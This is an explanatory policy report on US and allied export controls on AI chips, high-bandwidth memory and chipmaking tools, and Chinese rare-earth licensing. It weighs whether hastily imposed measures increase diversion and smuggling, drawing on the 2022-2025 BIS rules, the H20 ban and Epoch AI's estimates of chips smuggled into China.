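# Export controls on advanced chips and critical minerals, and whether hasty measures increase diversion and proliferation

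## Concentrated supply, export controls and the argument about haste

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country or pass between foreign parties. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence and to the machines that make those chips, mainly to keep both from China. The Netherlands, where the most important maker of those machines is based, also restricts their export. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, some of which are used in strong magnets. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of these elements.

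Some of these measures took effect on publication or within days, usually before the public could comment. Here, a "rapid measure" means any tightening or easing of controls introduced in this way. Critics argue that rapid measures backfire by causing controlled goods and know-how to leak to the buyers the government wants to exclude. Defenders reply that delay and leniency cause more leakage. Judging between them requires knowing how few suppliers there are and how little a government can learn from a licence once the goods have shipped.

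### How few suppliers there are

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University. Google and Amazon account for much of the rest, and China's Huawei for a small but growing share. World capacity at the end of 2025 was 17.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. The two figures probably differ because Google builds its chips largely for its own data centres, so they add to capacity but few are sold to outside buyers.

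One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. It earned a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover both old and new generations of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of the newest.

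TSMC in turn depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch firm ASML says that only it has this technology, on which it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years. Sterling reported for Reuters in July 2026, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, that China can neither make nor obtain an EUV machine. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

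The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the concentration of these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100. HBM scores 4,174, but the newer shares above give about 3,900 because Samsung has gained on SK Hynix. Cloud computing scores only 1,410.

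In rare earths, concentration rises along the supply chain. In 2024, China accounted for 60% of world mining of the elements used in magnets, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet-making, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Its share of magnet-making had been about 50% in 2005. Akimitsu finds that refining is also more concentrated than ore in the ground across minerals with reported reserves. So countries built this concentration, and others could build alternatives, but slowly. Fishman says a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. New American projects and higher Malaysian output modestly reduced the concentration of refining in 2025, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook.

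### Leverage and exposure

In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) coined the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to shut adversaries out of a network whose central points it controls. They studied the SWIFT bank-messaging system and the internet, but the reasoning also applies to a supply chain with one or two sellers at some stage.

Fishman counts a large market share as a chokepoint only if the target has no substitute in the short term and the controlling country can hurt the target a great deal while hurting itself little. His counterexample is the medical mask. The United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists several factors that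 determine how long the "short term" lasts: the cost of switching, the time it takes to qualify a new supplier, the stocks in hand and the time it takes to build new plants. A buyer with warning can increase its stocks and start building, which is one reason timing matters so much.

Losing access to rare earths hurts manufacturers more than paying higher prices for them. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add about 0.1% to the cost of a car, yet some carmakers stopped production in 2025 when Chinese magnets did not arrive. According to Fishman, China earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. By contrast, the IEA estimates that full controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, though this figure measures how much production depends on the supply and is not a forecast of losses.

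Every country in the chain is vulnerable to supply disruptions. American firms design the chips, but they rely on Taiwan to fabricate them, on South Korea for most of the HBM, on the Netherlands for EUV machines and on China for magnets. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

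Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because each use gives other countries a reason to do without it. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, said in Sterling's Reuters report that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

### How a licence works, and where its reach ends

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules and gives a military reason for them. Its October 2023 revision of the chip controls describes controlling advanced chips as critical to limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of these weapons and surveillance systems, and BIS says China seeks the chips to surpass the military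 capabilities of the United States and its allies.

An exporter first compares its product with a list that gives each controlled item a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. The exporter then looks up the destination and checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations. Exports to these organisations need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. If the product, destination, buyer or intended use requires a licence, the exporter applies for one. It often needs an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares what it will do with the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission.

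Officials then review the application, starting from a published presumption. Under the 2023 chip rule, they presumed denial for Macau and for countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. They presumed approval for the other countries the rule covered, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. If officials grant the licence, the exporter can ship the goods, and an American official may later visit the buyer to check whether they are there. In China, these visits need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which also issues China's own export licences.

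A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Singapore never enters the United States. BIS can still regulate it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

For chips, the technical description on the list is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each value the chip works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many operations with 16-bit values, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data, and the rule uses the lower one. TPP describes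 a single chip, so a buyer can reach the same total by wiring together enough weaker chips, though with some loss of efficiency and greater use of electricity.

Nearly all of this happens at or before the sale. The legal duty continues afterwards, so a company in Singapore that resells a controlled chip to Shanghai also needs a licence. But a reseller who intends to break the rule will not apply, and the original exporter can no longer track the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three abilities that the chip controls assume somebody has: verifying the use and the user after sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a restricted party from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or from weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these. Chinese law does not help either. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone in China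 may trade the banned chips as long as they have paid the taxes.

In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Xeons it got through shell companies, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Later American controls covered all of China, partly because the attempt to single out military buyers had failed.

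A safeguard is anything that lets a government know or limit where an item goes after sale, such as checks on buyers, inspections, location checks, caps on quantity, and cooperation with other governments. An export control can come with many safeguards or hardly any.

### Diversion, remote access and proliferation

Public argument about leaks often confuses diversion, transshipment, remote access and proliferation. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that its licence or the law does not allow. It often involves transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country, although most transshipment is lawful. Remote access means using chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in another country. Proliferation is the spread of a militarily useful capability to more states or groups, by any route.

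Diversion and proliferation can each occur without the other. A Chinese firm that rents H100s in Malaysia gains computing power without any chip crossing a border, and it may not have broken any rule. A licensed sale to China spreads the capability without diversion, and so does a chip that Huawei designs and has made in China. If China licenses magnets for a car factory and they end up in an American missile, that is diversion under Chinese law, but it doesn't give the United States a new capability, because it already had missiles.

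### The argument about haste

The case against rapid measures has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A sudden measure cuts legal supply while demand stays where it was, so buyers will pay a premium to anyone who can get the goods to them.
2. Neither the seller nor the licensing agency can see where the goods go after the sale.
3. Safeguards take time to build, so a government that acts in days acts without them.
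4. Therefore more goods reach unapproved hands than under a slower measure with better safeguards.

There is some evidence that a gap between demand and legal supply increases black-market demand. After the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, black-market demand for the far stronger B200 jumped. It eased once Nvidia said that licences were coming, according to a Financial Times investigation reported by Tom's Hardware. But a ban with a year's notice opens the same gap on the day it begins. Sellers' ignorance of where their goods end up does not depend on speed either. Only the lack of safeguards is specific to haste, so the argument that hasty controls increase diversion depends on it.

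The record of the first American chip controls, issued in October 2022, gives the critics some support. Companies and others who commented to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for consultation before publication and for more time before rules took effect, so that firms could build proper compliance programmes. One said that the agency had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. Another thought that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS rejected the charge of excessive complexity, but its revision a year later simplified the calculation for chips and added five new "red flags", or warning signs for sellers. Some of the safeguards therefore arrived a year after the ban. Still, firms with sales at stake have an interest in delay, and confusion need not increase diversion. The commenter who complained of complexity also expected cautious firms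 to "over-comply" and turn away lawful business.

Of the safeguards lost to haste, allied cooperation is the most obvious. If Washington acts alone, a Chinese chipmaker can move its order from an American toolmaker to a Japanese or Dutch one. Lawfare described the choice in 2022 as one between acting alone immediately and taking more time to bring allies in.

Defenders of speed argue that buyers use a delay to stockpile. BIS told commenters that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese users acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS was defending its own decision, and the delay it described never happened, but there are reports of actual stockpiling. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese chip firms hurried to buy machines and spare parts after news that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join the American restrictions. Before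 the December 2024 controls, the Biden administration negotiated with those two governments for months to keep orders from shifting to their companies, but an analyst told Stars and Stripes (2024) that the delay also let Chinese buyers stockpile the items at issue. Both reports are thinly sourced, the first to industry insiders and the second to a single unnamed analyst. Still, the mechanism needs little proof, because buyers can legally place orders of any size until controls take effect.

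The interview series ChinaTalk includes a sharper version of the complaint, that consulting everyone produces more than 200 pages of rules acceptable to all but leaves a full year between updates, during which China finds the loopholes and stocks up. Fishman likewise advises against tightening controls gradually, because the target starts to adapt as soon as the first restriction is imposed.

Defenders of the controls also assume that open sale would supply far more chips than smuggling could. Smugglers have to find shell companies, pay middlemen and do without the manufacturer's support, while a licensed dealer can simply ship the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which is not trivial, but about two-thirds of the country's computing capacity still came from other sources.

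### An invented example

Suppose a country buys 100,000 advanced chips a year legally and smugglers bring in another 5,000 for users the seller would refuse. The exporting government then bans the legal sales, either overnight or with some months' notice. The figures below are made up and cover the year of the ban.

| | Bought legally | Smuggled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100,000 | 5,000 | 105,000 |
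| Sudden ban | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Ban announced in advance | 50,000 (stockpiled) | 15,000 | 65,000 |

The sudden ban cuts the total number of chips reaching the country by 71%, even though smuggling rises sixfold. A critic who counts only smuggled chips will call it a failure. The announced ban leads to half as much smuggling as the sudden ban, but more than twice as many chips reach the country in total. The sudden ban would let in more chips than the announced one only if smugglers brought in more than 65,000, which is 13 times as many as before the ban.

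However, comparing the bans over only one year makes the sudden ban look better than it may be, because buyers stockpile once but smuggling can continue. If both rates of smuggling held, the sudden ban would let in 30,000 chips every year, and the announced ban would let in 15,000 a year after the first rush. By the end of the fourth year, the sudden ban would have let in more chips in total, 120,000 compared with 110,000. Whether the rates would hold depends on why smuggling was lower under the announced ban. The advantage may last if the government used the notice period to set up inspections and bring in allies. But if smuggling was low only because buyers had stockpiled, it will rise as those chips age.

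The example also leaves out new production. Brookings argues against keeping chip sales to a trickle because scarcity will push China to invest more in its own AI industry. That is an objection to how strict the controls are, not how quickly they are imposed. It also applies to the announced ban, which would have given Chinese chipmakers a head start.

A sudden ban can still include safeguards. An agency could prepare buyer checks and inspections in private and publish them together with the ban. The stockpiling reports suggest that agreements with allies are harder to keep secret.

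So evidence that diversion has increased is not evidence that total access has, and vice versa. A run of smuggling prosecutions after a ban may show that diversion has risen, but it cannot show that the country has more chips than it would have had under open sale. Which measure matters depends on what the control is for. Total access is the right measure if the aim is to limit a country's overall computing power. It is of little use if the aim is to keep chips from a particular weapons laboratory, because every row of the table includes enough smuggled chips to supply a laboratory that needs 2,000. When controls are eased, licensed sales may well draw customers away from smugglers, and diversion can then fall while total access rises.

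## The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024: thresholds, warning time and stockpiles

BIS built the American chip controls in four main steps between October 2022 and January 2025. Each time, it invited public comments only after issuing the rule, and firms had to comply before the comment period closed.

| Rule | Firms had to comply from | Comments closed | Safeguards that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
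| October 2022: AI chips and chipmaking tools | 7, 12 and 21 October 2022, depending on the provision | 12 December 2022, later extended | A model certificate for checking supply chains |
| October 2023: new chip thresholds | 17 November 2023 for most provisions | 18 December 2023 | Five warning signs for sellers, and advance notice of some sales to China |
| December 2024: HBM and more tools | 2 December 2024, or 31 December for HBM and tools | 31 January 2025, later extended | Eight more warning signs |
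| January 2025: contract chipmakers | 31 January 2025 | 14 March 2025 | Lists of vetted chip designers and packagers, and quarterly reports |

Those are the legal dates, but buyers sometimes had much longer to prepare because news of a rule could reach them months before BIS published it.

### The two tests of October 2022

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an AI chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two tests. Its total processing performance (TPP) had to be at least 4,800, though the rule did not yet use that term. It also had to be able to exchange data with chips other than its working memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions.

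Link speed matters because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. A link-speed threshold therefore covers chips suited to large clusters and exempts gaming cards that compute quickly but have slow links.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, just met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 scores about 15,800, and its links run at 900 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia only had to lower one of the two numbers. It made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers with links of 400 gigabytes a second and did not reduce the 8-bit and 16-bit computing power that AI training mostly uses. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence, even though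 its processing power was more than three times the threshold.

Slower links put buyers at a disadvantage, though programmers can reduce it by arranging the work so that chips communicate less. In written testimony to the House science committee, the analyst Gregory Allen called the H800 a degraded H100 and discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of it. The final training run of one DeepSeek model took about 2.8 million H800 hours, which the company priced at $5.576 million by assuming $2 per chip-hour. Those figures exclude hundreds of earlier experiments. The run is good evidence that the H800 could train a strong model, but not of how much the slower links held DeepSeek back.

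These sales were legal, so they were not diversion. BIS had set the threshold badly, but it is unclear whether haste caused the mistake. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees but skipped the usual notice and comment for new technology controls, citing the urgency of countering China's actions. A public draft might have exposed the gap. But Nvidia, the company best placed to spot the gap, stood to profit from it, and a draft would have let it start redesigning its chips sooner. The rule did confuse exporters. Kendler (2022), the BIS official who briefed companies on 13 October, had already received more than 100 questions about the six-day-old rule. Clearer guidance would not have stopped sales of the H800, however, because the threshold allowed them.

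BIS was also slow to close the gap. Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, and BIS did not issue a correction until October 2023, so Chinese companies had about a year of legal purchases. BIS could have published the rule just as quickly and still corrected it sooner.

### How the October 2023 rule closed the gap

In the revised thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the link-speed test with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, although it told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed measure. A data-centre chip now fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, as the H800's was, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92.

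The density test was meant to stop a different workaround, in which a designer splits a powerful chip into smaller ones that the buyer wires back together. A chip with a TPP of 9,000, for example, could be split into three chips of 3,000, each below the 4,800 threshold. But if each measured 400 square millimetres, its density would be 3,000 ÷ 400 = 7.5, and it would still need a licence. An older design with the same TPP of 3,000 but an area of 800 square millimetres would have a density of 3.75. It would fall into a lighter tier, which required the seller to notify BIS before shipping to China and wait 25 days for an answer.

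BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The second rule was better than the first in these two respects, and BIS credited public comments, discussions with allies and a year of experience enforcing the controls. This is probably the best evidence in the American record that taking more time improves a rule. But Nvidia still designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new thresholds. Some chip will fit under any published threshold, whether the agency takes a week or a year to choose it.

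### Six months' warning on memory

By 2024 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, needed to get both processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside them from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM and more of the tools for making advanced chips. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to certain tools made abroad, which could now fall under American law because they contained a chip that required American technology to make.

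The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters of HBM and tools had until 31 December to comply. They also had earlier warning, because plans for the memory controls had leaked nearly six months before the rule, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest estimate of what buyers did with that time. It estimates that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement and the compliance date. Huawei's best processor of the time, the Ascend 910C, takes eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million processors. That is roughly two years' supply at the rate SemiAnalysis thought Huawei was shipping AI processors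 in 2025.

These figures deserve some caution because SemiAnalysis sells its research and does not show how it arrived at the Samsung number. It is also vague about the period, giving one month in one sentence and "that one quarter" in the next. Even so, the direction is hard to doubt, since Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, Chinese customers wanted as much as they could get, and the sales were lawful until the deadline.

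If the estimate is roughly right, more than half the stockpile arrived after BIS had published the rule. BIS chose to allow the grace period, whereas the leak was an accident, or at least not a policy. It could have made the memory controls binding at once, as it did with the new warning signs for sellers in the same rule. Some of the orders would then have arrived earlier, because buyers knew from the leak what to expect, but Samsung could hardly have rushed to meet a deadline without knowing the date.

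Smuggling followed the deadline on a smaller scale. Patel and colleagues describe suppliers that mounted HBM on chips that did not work and shipped the packages to China, apparently so that someone could recover the memory. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in early 2025, but say other routes may exist.

In 2024 CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory and its best hope of making HBM at home, expected to be added to the Entity List and stockpiled what Patel and colleagues call years' worth of chipmaking tools. BIS had still not listed it when they wrote in September 2025. CXMT was already expanding and would have bought some of the tools anyway. But the worst outcome for a government considering a control is that a rumour leads buyers to stock up and the control never follows.

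### The lag between Washington and its allies

BIS usually exempts toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands from its tool controls, on the understanding that their own governments will adopt similar rules. Patel and colleagues find that those rules often come six months later, or never. In the meantime American firms cannot sell, and Chinese chipmakers place rush orders with Japanese toolmakers, several of which earn well over 40% of their revenue in China. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool can also reach China through a third country.

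Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. That total includes both stockpiling and the ordinary cost of building factories, and nobody outside the company can separate the two. The spending is therefore better evidence that Huawei could still buy tools than that it bought them early because of any particular rule.

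In 2022, BIS described its chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export control regime adopted one. Waiting for allies to act through such a regime could have taken a very long time, because the main regime for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and Russia is a member.

Waiting for allied consent would have gained little on chips, because American companies designed the leading AI chips and the foreign direct product rule reached the Taiwanese factories that made them. Allied consent mattered much more for chipmaking tools, but there was still a case for the United States to act first. During negotiations, American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could all sell to China. Once the United States had acted, only the Japanese and Dutch firms could, and American tools and engineers were hard to replace. From 12 October 2022, American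 citizens and residents also needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, regardless of who had made the equipment. The Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to join the following year, so acting alone did not rule out cooperation, although it may have made a fuller agreement harder to reach.

BIS warned that a delay in 2022 would have led to stockpiling. The closest test of that warning came in 2024, when buyers stockpiled memory much as BIS had predicted. The product was different and the buyers were more experienced, but this evidence suggests that acting in 2022 without waiting was the better choice. The mistake was leaving the gap between American and allied tool controls open for so long afterwards.

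### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The other half of Huawei's supply came from TSMC, which American rules barred from making advanced dies for Huawei. A die is the bare piece of silicon cut from a wafer, before it is packaged with memory. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei, because someone else placed the orders. This failure had nothing to do with how much notice the controls gave.

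One of those customers was Sophgo, a little-known Chinese chip designer affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a die from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to the intermediaries and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, cites sources who said that the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

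The number of dies that got through is less certain. Government officials put it at more than 2 million, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated about 3 million, as cited in Mezha's *TSMC faces $1 billion fine for unknowingly supplying chips to Huawei*. Patel and colleagues say more than 2.9 million. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been far less alarmed in the autumn of 2024, when its *Fab Whack-A-Mole* referred to thousands of wafers and described the volume as relatively low compared with Huawei's production in China. A range of 2 to 3 million seems fair, but the estimates may well share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

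Firmer, physical evidence came in October 2025, when TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). A 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make about 1.45 million processors, close to the 1.6 million for which Huawei had memory. Huawei could therefore build AI chips in quantity before Chinese factories were ready to supply them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, raises the possibility that TSMC made all or nearly all of the 910B and 910C dies. He defends the controls and wants to show how little China can make by itself, but if he is right, this one leak also supplied most of Huawei's AI business for two years.

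TSMC made these dies at least a year after the first chip controls, which was plenty of time to set up customer checks. A contract chipmaker can't always tell who created the design it receives, but *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* (Tom's Hardware) points out that this design had tens of billions of transistors and would have been very expensive to develop, which was odd for a company like Sophgo.

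As part of a new set of warning signs in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told chipmakers to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was not enough (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance threshold, and the warning sign did not cover them. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and have a different company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts even barred the factory from examining the design files that might have revealed the customer's intent.

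### Controlled unless shown otherwise

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the starting point. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) Until then, a foundry could generally rely on a customer's description of a chip unless something looked suspicious. Now BIS presumed that any advanced logic chip exceeded the threshold and was meant for a data centre. The foundry needed a licence unless it could overcome that presumption in one of three ways, which WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) summarises:

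- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or meets conditions that make it "authorized", and attests that the chip is below the threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the transistor count is low enough.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the count.

The limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors, or 35 billion and later 40 billion for chips without HBM, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. The count covers the whole finished package, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading the transistors over several dies.

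BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. A designer based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorized if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to supply details for the foundry to report to BIS every quarter. The vetting form includes questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

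A company like Sophgo, based in China, can be neither approved nor authorized. Its own statement about its chip is no longer accepted as evidence, and an Ascend die could pass only if the packager misreported the transistor count. This is a real safeguard because the foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and the packager knows what went into the package, so neither has to rely on the customer for those facts.

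BIS also acted quickly, making the rule effective on 16 January and giving firms two weeks to comply, with comments to follow. An agency can therefore act quickly and still include safeguards, at least when it already knows what it wants to check. Commenters had been asking for clearer instructions on how to verify a chip's performance since the first rule, more than two years earlier. If BIS had issued the presumption in October 2023 instead of the 50-billion-transistor warning, it might have kept a large share of the dies from Huawei.

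It is unclear whether the presumption has stopped such orders. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues still believed TSMC was making network switches and server processors for Huawei through shell companies, though they offered less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies. In April 2026 BIS loosened one part of the rule by giving designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*. In November it tightened another part by narrowing the ways chips from other designers can escape the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

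## The H20 ban of 2025 and estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 thresholds. It performs about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, so its TPP is about 2,400, half the level at which the strictest controls began. But its memory is fast, which matters more than raw computing power for inference (running a finished model for users). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 for inference, and estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the 2025 ban.

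### A ban of three months

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to an Nvidia filing (2025). The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that AMD's competing MI308 fell under the same restriction.

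The H20 ban took effect at least as quickly as any of the rules from 2022 to January 2025. The government informed Nvidia directly, with no grace period and no draft for comment. It added no new checks on where chips went after sale.

The United States eased the ban just as abruptly. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve licences for the H20, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) called a dramatic reversal. S&P Global reported that some lawmakers asked President Trump to reconsider. China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because Chinese restrictions replaced the American ones, it is hard to tell how the American reversal affected smuggling.

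### A billion dollars of smuggled chips

Ten days after Nvidia's announcement, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025) summarised the investigation for Reuters, which could not verify the report. Using sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, the newspaper found that the B200, one of Nvidia's newest "Blackwell" chips, was widely available and that distributors were also selling the older H100 and H200. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products makes little technical or financial sense because it services only authorised products.

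One company in Anhui province and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth of B200 racks since mid-May, at $489,000 each, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. That is about 800 racks, so if each held eight chips, as AI servers typically do, they sold around 6,500 B200s in two months.

Epoch AI converts the whole $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, and treats this as a minimum. The figure is good evidence that a large black market existed, but it doesn't show that the market had grown, because there is no comparable figure for the three months before the ban.

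### Epoch AI's count of diverted chips

Every smuggled chip must be diverted from a lawful supply chain outside China and then sold inside China, so Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. It counts only chips that physically entered China, not chips elsewhere that Chinese users access remotely.

The diversion estimate starts with a database of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations and excluding attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a student with six A100s. The two largest involve staff at the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). It puts the Super Micro case at roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 = 140,000 H100e.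 Megaspeed adds about 111,000. Together, these two cases make up 89% of the database's total of about 282,000 H100e.

Epoch then corrects for two opposite errors. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate. Many smugglers are never caught, so it assumes that the known cases are only about 25% of the total. A rough version of the calculation is:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

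Epoch bases its 25% detection rate partly on research into tax evasion, about 25% of which comes to light, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which does. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But American investigators can do little in China, while tax inspectors work inside their own country. Investigations also take time, so the share of 2025 smuggling that had surfaced by April 2026 was probably lower than the share for 2024.

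The main text of *Diversion and resale* gives the detection rate a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. The medians are 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate. It has more effect on the low end of the estimate, which is 282,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and 376,000 at 60%.

Epoch's own median from the diversion evidence is 530,000 H100e, well below 900,000, mainly because Epoch discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Taking the middle of each range cuts the Super Micro case to about 106,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case to about 56,000, which leaves about 191,000 in the database. The table shows the results with and without these discounts.

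| Detection rate | 80% accuracy only (H100e) | 80% accuracy and case discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,260,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

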